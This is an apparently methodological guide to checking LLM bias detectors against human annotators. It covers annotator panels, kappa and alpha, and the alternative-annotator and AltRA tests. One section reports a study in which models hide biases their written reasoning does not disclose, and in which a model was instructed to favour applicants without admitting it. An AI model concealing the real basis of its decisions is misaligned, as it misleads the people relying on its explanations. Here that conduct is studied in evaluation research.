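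For a political audit, the auditor should recruit people with different politics and record their views alongside their labels. In the second study, each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Balancing the annotators for each post is better than balancing only the panel as a whole, because even with a balanced panel, one newspaper's articles might happen to go mostly to liberals.

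Percentages can make a small panel seem more diverse than it is. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), which had people judge political statements, reports that 27% of its annotators were left-wing, 18% rather left-leaning, 27% moderate and 27% rather right-leaning, with none listed as right-wing. The age figures add up to 11 people, so 27% is three people. In groups this small, one annotator's unusual judgments can look like a partisan difference.

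The right mix of annotators depends on what the audit claims to measure. They should resemble American readers if the audit measures how slanted American readers find a chatbot, but training matters more if it measures whether articles break a detailed set of rules. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.47 among three annotators who marked biased words, and 0.61 between the two most experienced. The paper concludes that experience improves agreement. That is plausible, but three people form only three pairs, so the most experienced pair had a one-in-three chance of agreeing best even if experience had no effect.

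### What annotators read and know

Annotators and the detector should work from the same text, definitions and answer options. Otherwise they may disagree only because their tasks differed. For example, if the detector gets whole articles and the annotators get single sentences, the detector may correctly flag a missing counter-argument that the annotators could not have noticed.

Annotators usually need practice as well as instructions. For *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), nine people familiar with Indian politics studied a manual with definitions and examples. Trainers explained distinctions such as factual criticism versus ideological bias. The annotators then labelled practice articles in repeated rounds until their labels were stable, before starting the actual annotation independently.

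This catches misunderstandings early, but after enough rounds, annotators may also learn to reproduce their trainers' opinions. High agreement then shows that they have learned the guidelines, which could themselves be slanted. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites research in which changing the amount of detail in the guidelines significantly changed the labels, and more detail didn't always help.

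Annotators shouldn't know where a text comes from, for the same reason that the detector shouldn't. In the original version of the Austrian manifesto experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, found signs that human coders relied on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous. (The paper's abstract describes coders as less likely to choose "anti-immigration" for the radical right. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers reanalysed the original data, they found the opposite, so the wording is probably a slip.)

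Hiding a text's source can take more than deleting the party's name. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also removed gender-sensitive language, presumably because it can reveal a party's politics, and references to neighbouring sentences. If annotators and the detector are both given the party's name, they may agree closely because they make the same mistake. If only the annotators are given it, a detector that classifies the text correctly will seem biased.

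Labelers should not see the detector's answer either. Fang and colleagues mention saving time by having a strong model, preferably not the detector, draft labels for people to verify. This seems a poor choice for a bias audit, because a person who reads "biased" and a sensible explanation has little reason to overrule it on a borderline text. The check will therefore overstate how well people and models agree. It is safer for people to label first and look at the model's answers afterwards.

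### A check in which people read summaries

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots treat users differently by sex, race or religion. For example, when a founder asked for an email proposing how to divide shares among three founders, Grok 4 suggested 40% for the user if he was a man and an equal third if she was a woman. The detector, GPT-5 mini, scored the bias from 1 to 5 based on three full answers to each version of a question.

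Staab and colleagues then compared its scores with people's. Many answers were a page long, so showing them all to participants was impractical. GPT-5.2 therefore condensed the three answers for each version into about six bullet points, and participants rated the bias in these summaries.

The 75 participants each received 15 questions and an attention check, which consisted of two identical summaries. Staab and colleagues excluded 26 people who failed to rate these as showing no difference and two who gave nearly constant answers, leaving 47. They had planned for three people to rate each question, but the average was about two, and 93 of the 352 questions had only one rater.

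People generally gave higher scores where the detector did, but their scores fell in a narrower range. They scored answers higher than the detector did when its scores were low, and somewhat lower when its scores were high. Staab and colleagues attribute this partly to the summaries.

The summaries could explain both effects. GPT-5.2 was instructed to look for differences between the versions, which could make nearly identical answers seem less alike. It was also instructed to focus on substance over "superficial tone", but to mention any clear differences in style. Changes of tone were among the most common biases in the questions about sex, so the summaries may have hidden some of what the detector had found.

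Compression can also have more ordinary causes. Staab and colleagues chose the questions partly by the detector's score and included extra high-scoring ones. Some of those scores will have been high by chance, and a second rater, human or not, would tend to give lower scores. Careless participants who stay near the middle of the scale have a similar effect. Having people read the full answers to even 30 of the questions would have helped separate these explanations.

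Staab and colleagues found it reassuring that two people's ratings differed about as much as a person's and the detector's. That standard is easy to meet when people disagree a lot, as they did here, with an average standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale. The summaries also came from a model made by the same company as the detector. If both models miss the same kind of bias, the participants had no chance to see it.

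### Mistakes and differences of opinion

When annotators disagree, one of them may have misread the text or the rules, or they may have understood both and still differ. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) calls the first kind resolvable, because better design can reduce it, and the second irreducible, because it comes from who the annotators are. The paper describes the boundary between them as a continuum.

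The auditor can get some idea of which kind of disagreement they have by returning a few texts to the same annotators weeks later. Annotators who contradict themselves are probably guessing or not paying attention. If a clearer rule removes the disagreement, as it removed much of it in one task that Nakamura and colleagues rewrote, the old rule was the cause. If annotators stand by their labels and disagree along political lines, they probably have a real difference of view.

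A majority vote treats all of these disagreements as mistakes by the minority. Suppose three left-leaning and two right-leaning annotators label each article, and every right-leaning annotator sees bias in one newspaper's coverage of abortion while no left-leaning one does. The majority label will always be "unbiased", but replacing one left-leaning annotator with a right-leaning one would change it to "biased" every time. In both cases the final labels look unanimous, and the auditor has in effect decided the result by choosing the panel. Sap and colleagues consider majority votes inadequate for judging toxicity for similar reasons.

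Settling differences through discussion can hide just as much. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, all three annotators marked 119 words as biased, and two of the three marked another 97, which the group then discussed. Nearly half of the 216 words depended on that discussion. In one statement, one annotator had marked "on abortion rights", while the other two had marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". The group adopted the majority's choice. Judging by the wording, that seems right to me, but in other cases the most senior or stubborn person may win, so the auditor should keep the labels from before the discussion.

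The number of people needed per text depends on whether annotators disagree mostly because they make mistakes or because readers really do differ. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Beyond five, the money is usually better spent on labeling more texts. But if 60% of readers would call an article biased and 40% would not, a majority of three will choose "biased" only 65% of the time, and another three annotators might well reverse the result. Estimating how divided readers are takes many more people per text, at least for a subset of the texts. Even short political statements took about a minute each to label in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, so having five people label 300 of them would take 25 hours of work in total.

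### When more than one label is defensible

Sometimes a single careful reader would accept either label, such as when an article has a loaded headline above a fair report. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing people to choose one label in such cases can lead an auditor to choose the wrong detector. People and models may accept the same labels but pick different ones when they have to choose, and the usual comparison counts this as disagreement.

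In a hypothetical set of 200 articles, 40 are clearly biased, 100 are clearly fair, and 60 could reasonably be labeled either way. When people have to choose one label, they give the writer the benefit of the doubt and label the 60 unbiased. Detector A accepts only "unbiased" for these 60 and labels 125 of the 140 clear articles correctly. Detector B accepts both labels for the 60, as people do, but picks "biased" when it has to choose one. It labels 135 of the clear articles correctly.

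| Agreement with people | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must choose one label | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Everyone may choose both labels | 62.5% | 97.5% |

A scores much better than B on the usual check, but it would be the better choice only if the auditor wanted to predict which single label people would pick. Suppose the audit is instead meant to count articles that a reader could reasonably call biased, of which there are 100. If the errors on the clear articles cancel out, A will report about 40 and B, when allowed to give both labels, about 100.

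The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Detectors chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all the labels that raters found acceptable. In one task on the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a common measure of agreement. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

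The existing human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other labels people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on how the models behaved. The 31% is therefore the worst result under those assumptions. When they assumed that people seldom accept a second label, the best of the standard measures did almost as well as theirs. None of the tasks they describe was about political bias. They show convincingly how the wrong choice can happen, but provide less evidence of how often it does. Bias labels may be especially vulnerable to this problem because even experts often disagree about them.

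The simplest remedy is a "maybe" option with an exact meaning, such as "choose this if both labels are reasonable". *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of bias in news about Israel and Gaza, reserved its "unclear" label for a different case, texts without enough context to determine the direction of bias. Alternatively, annotators can select every label they find reasonable, although this takes more effort. An auditor who already has a set of forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of it. In the simulations, 100 texts with both kinds were enough to choose detectors almost as well as with complete data.

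### Checks by the researchers themselves

Many audits have no outside annotators. The human benchmark in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* came from three researchers, who labelled the texts independently and settled their differences through discussion. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. Staab and colleagues removed unsuitable questions from their test themselves. They also read the detector's explanations, found them mostly well reasoned, and cite this as further support for its scores.

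One objection to using such people is that they know what the project hopes to find. They often wrote the definition of bias, so they are likely to interpret it as the prompt's author intended. Colleagues also tend to have similar educations and often similar politics, so they may agree with each other much more than outsiders would. Reading the detector's explanations before judging its scores is an even weaker check, because a model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong label.

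Small checks can still reveal serious faults. If two colleagues read 50 flagged articles and find that 30 are plain weather reports, the detector is unfit for use, almost regardless of who the colleagues are. They can also discover that the detector attributes bias in quotations to the writer, or ignores the second half of long texts.

A detector can pass a small check and still raise many false alarms. If colleagues find no false alarms among 50 randomly chosen unbiased texts, the detector's false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. When only 1% of texts are biased, that rate would produce about six false flags for every biased text. More colleagues from the same office would narrow this uncertainty, but they couldn't reveal a political leaning they share with the detector. It would be a better use of the time to have even one person with opposing politics label the same texts without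 seeing anyone else's answers.

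## Measuring agreement between detector and human annotators

Once people have labelled a sample, the auditor can compare their labels with the detector's. Suppose a person and the detector have each labelled the same 200 articles:

| | Person: biased | Person: unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: biased | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Detector: unbiased | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

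*Percent agreement* is the share of texts that get the same label from both:

percent agreement = texts with matching labels / all texts = (12 + 162) / 200 = 87%

That sounds good, but a detector that called every article unbiased would agree with this person 90% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The detector flags 15% of the articles and the person flags 10%. If they flagged articles at these rates but independently of each other, they would both flag 1.5% (0.15 × 0.10) and both clear 76.5% (0.85 × 0.90), so they would agree on 78%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the detector covers:

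kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.41

The detector that never flags anything gets a kappa of exactly 0.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The person and the detector disagree on 26 of 200 articles, or 13%. Together they produced 400 labels, 50 of them "biased". Two labels drawn at random from these 400 would differ 21.9% of the time, which is the expected disagreement. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.13 / 0.219, which is also 0.41.

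Kappa and alpha can differ when one side flags far more articles than the other. Suppose a person flags 20 of 100 articles and a detector flags the same 20 plus 40 more. Kappa is 0.29 but alpha is 0.17, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each side's own flagging rate, while alpha uses a single pooled rate. The gap between flagging rates matters in an audit that reports rates of bias, which is a reason to prefer alpha.

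Alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and ratings on a scale. For ratings on a scale, the auditor chooses how much each disagreement counts, often by squaring the difference. A text rated −3 by one annotator and +3 by another then counts 36 times as much as one rated 1 and 2.

Neither measure is precise on a sample of this size. The 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.41 is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.6, mostly because the sample has so few biased articles.

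### When bias is rare

Many researchers judge kappa by fixed thresholds. Liu and colleagues cite 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and note that many texts demand 0.80. But kappa depends on how common bias is in the sample as well as on how good the detector is. The detector in the example catches 60% of the articles that the person flagged and clears 90% of the others. If these two rates stay fixed and only the share of biased articles changes, the results are as follows:

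| Biased articles in the sample | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 87% | 78% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 89% | 87% | 0.16 |

As bias becomes rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the detector hasn't changed. If kappa is lower on one newspaper, that newspaper may just be less biased, so an auditor can't conclude from the lower kappa that the detector handles it worse.

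The auditor's choice of sample has the same effect. In the earlier example, where annotators labelled 150 flagged and 150 unflagged articles out of 10,000, kappa is 0.76 for the unweighted labels and 0.60 after weighting. The unweighted figure applies to a collection in which the detector flags half of all articles, which is not true of these 10,000.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when one label dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because it handles unbalanced labels well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left it out because it can drop sharply on such labels even when raw agreement is high, a problem known as the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains the paradox by noting that when chance agreement is close to observed agreement, a small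 change in either can shift kappa substantially, even below zero.

The paradox is real, but it is also an easy way to excuse a bad result. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used a GPT-based annotator to label emotions in posts about how the QAnon conspiracy movement damages relationships. On a sample of 100 posts, the model agreed with one human rater about sadness 90% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26. The paper attributes the low kappa to the paradox, since nearly all the posts expressed sadness and chance agreement was about 86.5%, and it treats accuracy as a better measure of the model's usefulness.

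Only one contingency table fits the published figures, however. In it, the rater found no sadness in 12 posts, and the model found sadness in 10 of them. The model showed almost no ability to recognise posts without sadness, as the low kappa suggested. This may not matter much for a study of how many posts express sadness, because the model is right about most of them. The same failure on the rarer label would be a serious problem in a bias audit, because the rarer label there is usually "biased".

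Substitutes for kappa can hide the problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* uses two, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement in ways that don't lower the score when one label dominates. On the table of 200 articles, the detector that catches 12 of the 20 biased articles has a PABAK of 0.74 and an AC1 of 0.83. But the detector that never flags anything scores higher on both, at 0.80 and 0.89.

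*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement, which is better than reporting only one measure. Publishing the four counts in the table is better still, because readers can calculate every measure from them, including sensitivity and specificity. If the table has only a handful of biased texts, the auditor needs to label more of them, because no formula can make up for the shortage.

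The auditor should also calculate agreement separately for each kind of bias in the taxonomy. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, three models judged whether chatbots responded safely to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Similarly, an overall figure would not show whether a detector was excellent at spotting insults but poor at spotting missing viewpoints.

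### Correlation and constant offsets

When detectors give scores instead of labels, researchers often report a correlation, usually Pearson's r. It is 1 when the detector's scores, plotted against the annotators', lie on a rising straight line. Adding a constant to every detector score doesn't change r, nor does it change the correlations in Anthropic's check of its own grader.

Suppose people rate five answers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a left-right scale, and the detector rates them −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, even though the detector rates every answer one point too far right and would report that a balanced chatbot leans right by one point. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0.80, which reflects the error only mildly. The average difference between the two sets of scores shows the error most clearly and is easy to calculate.

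Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether 13 language models shift their political stance to suit the user. They gave the models short news items, sometimes with a description of the user's politics, an opinion from the user, or both. Three detectors, two of which were also among the tested models, scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and Fu and colleagues averaged the scores.

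To check these scores, three volunteers from their lab who weren't involved in the project rated 100 answers from −3 to +3. The average human rating and the average detector score correlated at 0.626, so the human ratings account for about 39% of the variation in the detectors' scores (0.626 squared). With 100 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.73.

Adding three points to every detector score would leave the correlation at 0.626. Fu and colleagues reasonably answer that they care about shifts in stance, not absolute positions. If the detectors place every answer three points too far right, subtracting the score without user information from the score with it removes the error. They acknowledge that they assume such errors are about the same in all conditions.

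The human check can't test that assumption, because all 100 answers came from the condition with both a description and an opinion. Fu and colleagues chose that condition because the three detectors agreed least there, which makes it a demanding test of whether the scores track people's judgments. But comparing the offset between conditions would have required human ratings from at least two of them. The correlation would also stay the same if the detectors exaggerated every lean by half, even though all the measured shifts would then be 50% too large.

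Different scales make these errors harder to see. If the volunteers had used the same −10 to +10 scale as the detectors, comparing the averages would have revealed an offset.

### How well people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.41 between a detector and a human annotator might be poor or about as good as possible, depending on how well people agree with each other. If two careful people reach 0.85 on the same texts, the detector is missing something that people can see. If they reach only 0.45, the detector agrees with a person nearly as well as another person would. The auditor therefore needs at least two people to label the same texts independently.

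Researchers should measure a detector's agreement with humans the same way they measure agreement between humans, but often they don't. They usually compare two individual annotators with each other, but compare the detector with a majority vote. A majority vote contains fewer individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with.

For example, say half of the texts are biased, and three people and a detector each label 80% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of texts, for a kappa of 0.36. The detector will agree with the majority of the three on 74%, for a kappa of 0.48. The detector therefore looks more accurate than a person, though its accuracy is the same.

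### The check in *Biases in the Blind Spot*

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden biases in models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application, such as the applicant's religion, and recorded whether the decision changed. They counted a hidden bias when decisions changed significantly more often in one direction and the model's written reasoning rarely cited the detail.

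Their detector read the reasoning and judged whether the model had cited the detail as a reason for its decision. This is a narrower task than judging whether a text is biased, but the number of biases they report depends on these judgments.

In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 samples, with a kappa of 0.737 between them. The team then compared eight candidate detectors with the human consensus. The best two, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2, each had a kappa of 0.79 and matched the consensus on 90% of samples. GPT-5-mini, the detector used in the study, had a kappa of 0.67 and matched it on 84%.

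The best detectors' 0.79 measures agreement with a consensus, while the 0.737 measures agreement between two individuals, so the higher figure doesn't show that the detectors outperform people. Chance could also explain much of the gap between the best detector and GPT-5-mini, because GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gave different labels to only 8 of the 100 samples. Both annotators were also authors of the paper, which may have raised their agreement.

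The most useful part of the check is the breakdown of errors. The annotators had marked each label as clear or uncertain. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same kappa (0.67 and 0.69), but GPT-5-mini made 8 errors on the 79 clear samples and 7 on the 21 uncertain ones, while Claude made 4 and 10. Errors on uncertain samples are partly differences of opinion. Errors on clear ones are simply wrong, and by that standard Claude was the better detector. Kappa can't distinguish them because it gives every disagreement the same weight. (Detectors with the same kappa can also have opposite political leanings.)

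When GPT-5-mini erred, it tended to over-detect, treating any mention of a detail as a reason for the decision. For example, it did this when the reasoning only repeated the purpose of a loan. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded a possible bias if the tested model's reasoning cited the detail in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, so over-detection makes them miss hidden biases. They consider this acceptable because they would rather miss some biases than report false ones.

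They also directly measured how the detector's errors change the audit's result, which few audits do. They instructed the model Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain applicants without admitting it, in 40 variations. Their method found 34 of the 40 biases, and over-detection caused all six misses. This result is more informative to an auditor than a kappa of 0.67, which doesn't show how the detector's errors affect the audit.

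Over-detection is harder to defend when the audit compares models, because it can affect some models more than others, and one kappa for 100 mixed samples cannot show this. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentions an applicant's background only to dismiss it, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The detector tended to count such remarks as reasons, so the method discarded more of Grok's possible biases than it should have. Grok was the only one of seven models with no hidden bias in university admissions, and part of that result may be due to the detector.

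### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas by eye leaves the auditor to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a formal rule in 2025, the *alternative annotator test*, which asks whether a model could take the place of one of the human annotators. It needs at least three people who have all labelled the same texts, preferably 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

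1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each text, compare that person's label and the model's label with those of the remaining annotators, and record which fits better.
3. Test statistically whether the model does at least as well as the person, minus an allowance.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

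Suppose the first annotator matches the other annotators better on 12 of 100 texts, the model matches them better on 10, and the two tie on the rest. The model is then 2 percentage points behind, well within an allowance of 10. The statistical test checks whether the true gap could still plausibly be larger than 10 points.

The allowance exists because a model is so much cheaper than a person that it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. It is 10 points when the annotators are crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. Experts get the largest allowance because they are harder to match and cost more to replace.

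The main limitation is that the same people have to label everything. In many projects, each crowd worker labels only a few texts, or the published data don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Calderon, Reichart, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they examined didn't meet the requirements. Their AltRA-Test removes this restriction.

### Replacing one label in three

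The AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels for each text, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It compares the agreement among three human labels with the agreement after the model's label replaces one of them:

1. Draw a random sample of the texts, as many as there are in the set, allowing the same text to come up more than once.
2. For each text drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. This gives the human panel.
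3. Make a copy of the panel and replace one random label in it with the model's. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin.
6. Repeat all this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds.

*Bootstrapping* draws new samples from the same texts to show how much the result would vary if the auditor had collected slightly different texts and labels.

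The margin is the largest fall in agreement that the auditor will accept:

margin = c × (k₀ / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here k is the number of labels in each panel and k₀ is the panel size for which the auditor chose c. The formula includes the fraction because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three. Omar and colleagues use panels of three throughout their main experiments, so the fraction equals 1 in those experiments. They recommend a c of 0.1, which lets disagreement rise by at most a tenth.

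If three people reach an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06. If alpha falls to 0.38 with the model's labels, the fall of 0.02 leaves 0.04 of the margin. The model passes if this remainder is below zero in only 3% of the rounds. With fewer texts the remainder would vary more between rounds, and if it were below zero in 10% of them, the same model would fail. On an easier task where people reach 0.80, the margin is only 0.02, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 would equal the margin and the model would fail.

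The margin is more generous than it looks because the model supplies only one of the panel's three labels, and so belongs to only two of the three pairs. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, an average fall of 0.06 across all three pairs means a fall of 0.09 in the two that include the model. In the first example, where people agree with each other at 0.40, a model that agrees with individual people at 0.31 is right at the limit. In general, the default lets a model disagree with people up to 15% more than they disagree with each other.

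### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models couldn't handle every kind of input, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, 71 pairs passed (35%). With the best prompt for each pair, 95 passed (47%).

The second figure is somewhat optimistic because an unsuitable model has up to a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, and trying up to five prompts gives it more chances. A majority vote of three prompts, which doesn't require choosing a prompt afterwards, passed in 83 cases (41%). This result is the fairer guide for an auditor who fixes the prompts in advance.

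Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models passed at rating restaurant reviews from one to five stars. With the default prompt, none passed at rating how persuasive an argument is or how severe hate speech is, which are tasks much closer to a bias audit. On hate speech, agreement among human annotators had an alpha of 0.53. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered alpha to about 0.50. That drop is within the allowed margin of 0.047, but the estimate wasn't certain enough for the model to pass. A failure therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse than people, because passing requires strong enough evidence that the drop is within the margin.

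To check whether the test picks the right models, they also used a dataset of small photographs of objects and animals whose correct labels are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but whether an article is slanted is seldom as clear as what a photo shows.

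About 100 texts are often enough. Models that passed with 300 texts needed at least 115 on average. In simulations where the model was more accurate than the simulated people, it passed 88% of the time with 100 texts and 98% with 200. Those simulations used four possible labels. With only two, such a model passed 82% of the time with 200 texts, and less often with 100. Most bias audits use yes-or-no labels, so 200 to 300 texts seems safer. At three human labels per text, that means 600 to 900 labels.

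The auditor should choose between the two tests before seeing any results, because the tests often disagree. On the nine datasets where both could run, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. In detecting irony, the AltRA-Test passed nine models and the alternative annotator test passed none. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the AltRA-Test passed four and the alternative annotator test passed nine. Omar and colleagues report that their test made better decisions in simulations, but these datasets have no known right answers.

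### One model out of four passes in every group

The conversational safety dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. It also records the annotators' age, education, gender and race, so Omar and colleagues could run the test separately in 13 groups. Four models had passed when the panels came from all 123 people: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller Gemma 3 12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma also passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and Luna failed among them and in two other groups.

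Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposes a poor fit that the overall test averages out. That can happen, but this example is weak evidence for it. All the failures were narrow, and a model had to pass in all 13 groups. Even with a 90% chance of passing in each, it would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time if the results were independent. Three models failed in the same group, which is more suggestive, but they were all tested against the same 22 people.

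Their simulations are better evidence. They included a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own view of the correct labels. When the larger group dominated the panel, a model that labelled like that group usually passed the test, but one that labelled like the smaller group rarely did, even if it made fewer mistakes by the smaller group's standards than that group's own members did. If most annotators in a political audit are liberal, the test will similarly favour a detector that labels as liberals do.

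An auditor can guard against this by running the test once with conservative annotators and once with liberal ones, and requiring a pass in both. Repeating the test for two groups creates a much smaller multiple-testing problem than repeating it for 13, but each text then needs three labels from each group, or 1,200 labels for 200 texts.

The test is also one-sided, so a model passes if it raises agreement, as happened in 49 of the 71 passing cases. This is often a good sign, because the model may be more consistent than a typical annotator. But if readers are truly divided over an article, a model that always sides with the majority also raises agreement, and its labels hide the division. For audits meant to show such divisions, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model fails if it changes agreement much in either direction. The stricter version needs considerably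 more texts.

### Why human agreement should be at least 0.2

The margin grows as people disagree more, which causes trouble when they barely agree at all. If three people label articles almost at random, replacing one of them with a coin toss changes nothing, so the coin toss passes. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that gives random labels:

| Alpha among the simulated people | How often random labels passed |
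|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | never |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% |
| below 0.05 | 62% to 92% |

They therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, which is somewhat above the level at which random labels start to pass. Experts who label bias in single sentences meet this threshold, with an alpha of about 0.4. If crowd workers agree no better than chance, the auditor would have to improve the labeling rules or their training before testing any model against them.

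Most of the group results on DICES-350 also fall below this threshold. Alpha was 0.20 across all 123 annotators, but it was below 0.20 in 8 of the 13 groups, including 0.14 among white annotators. A pass in those groups means less than a pass among Latinx annotators, who had the highest agreement at 0.25.

### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the model agrees with the pool of annotators about as closely as a typical member does, but the pool itself may be wrong. If annotators mistake harmless African American English for abuse, as they did in older hate speech datasets, a detector with the same bias will agree with them and can pass easily.

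A detector that doesn't share the annotators' prejudice is less likely to pass the test. In one simulation, annotators often made the same mistake on a text. Models that were more accurate than the annotators always passed if they shared this tendency, but passed 91% of the time if they didn't, because the test slightly penalised them for being right where the annotators were wrong.

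## Testing whether the errors favour one side

Suppose people have labelled 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning articles and found 20 biased articles in each group. Two detectors then label the same articles and make the following mistakes:

| | Missed, left | Wrongly flagged, left | Missed, right | Wrongly flagged, right | Reported rate, left | Reported rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
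| Detector 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Detector 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 30% |

Both detectors catch 30 of the 40 biased articles and wrongly flag 10 of the other 160, so they have the same accuracy (90%), sensitivity (75%), specificity (94%) and kappa (0.69). But Detector 1's results correctly show no difference between the groups, while Detector 2's show a gap of 20 points.

Calculating accuracy separately for each group doesn't reveal the problem either, because Detector 2 classifies 90% of the articles on each side correctly. But its mistakes on the left are all misses, while its mistakes on the right are all false alarms.

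Researchers often choose a detector by its *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly biased) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both detectors have an F1 of 0.75.

### Shared errors in 20 detectors

Stolwijk and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They reused 2,459 YouTube comments that human coders had labelled for an earlier study of whether people discuss satirical news videos differently from other news videos. The labels covered five concepts, including incivility, ideology and rationality. Four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B) labelled the comments again with five prompts each. One prompt came from the coders' instructions, three were rewordings of it, and the fifth came from a different study.

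Nearly all of these 20 detectors were 84% or 85% accurate on rationality, and the exceptions all used the smallest model. Yet 16 of the 20 reported a share of rational comments that differed significantly from the human coders' share. GPT-4o and Qwen found too few rational comments with the prompts based on the coders' instructions. The fifth prompt produced higher shares.

The errors also created a difference between the two kinds of video. In the human labels, rationality had no significant correlation with satire. In the labels from each of the 20 detectors, the correlation was positive, and for most detectors it differed significantly from the human result. Someone using one of these detectors could easily have reported that satire leads to more rational discussion.

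Stolwijk and colleagues then tested whether the detectors made the same mistakes. If 20 detectors were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, all of them would match the human label on only about 4% of comments (0.85²⁰). The real detectors all matched it on about 20%, perhaps because some comments are easy. But independent detectors would also seldom fail together, so at least 13 of the 20 would match the human label on nearly every comment. At least 13 of the real detectors matched it on only about 80% of comments.

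To find the best explanation, they simulated four sets of 20 detectors, each made by randomly flipping 15% of its starting labels. Two sets started from the human labels, and two from the models' most common label for each comment. In one set of each kind, the labels for the easy fifth of the comments were left unchanged. The set that best matched the real detectors started from the models' most common labels and left the easy comments unchanged. This suggests that the models deviate from the human coders in a common direction, in which case a panel of them would mostly repeat the shared error.

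The simulation can't show what caused that error. Four of the five prompts used the same instructions, so the wording may have caused some of it. The human coders may also have been consistently wrong about some comments that the models got right.

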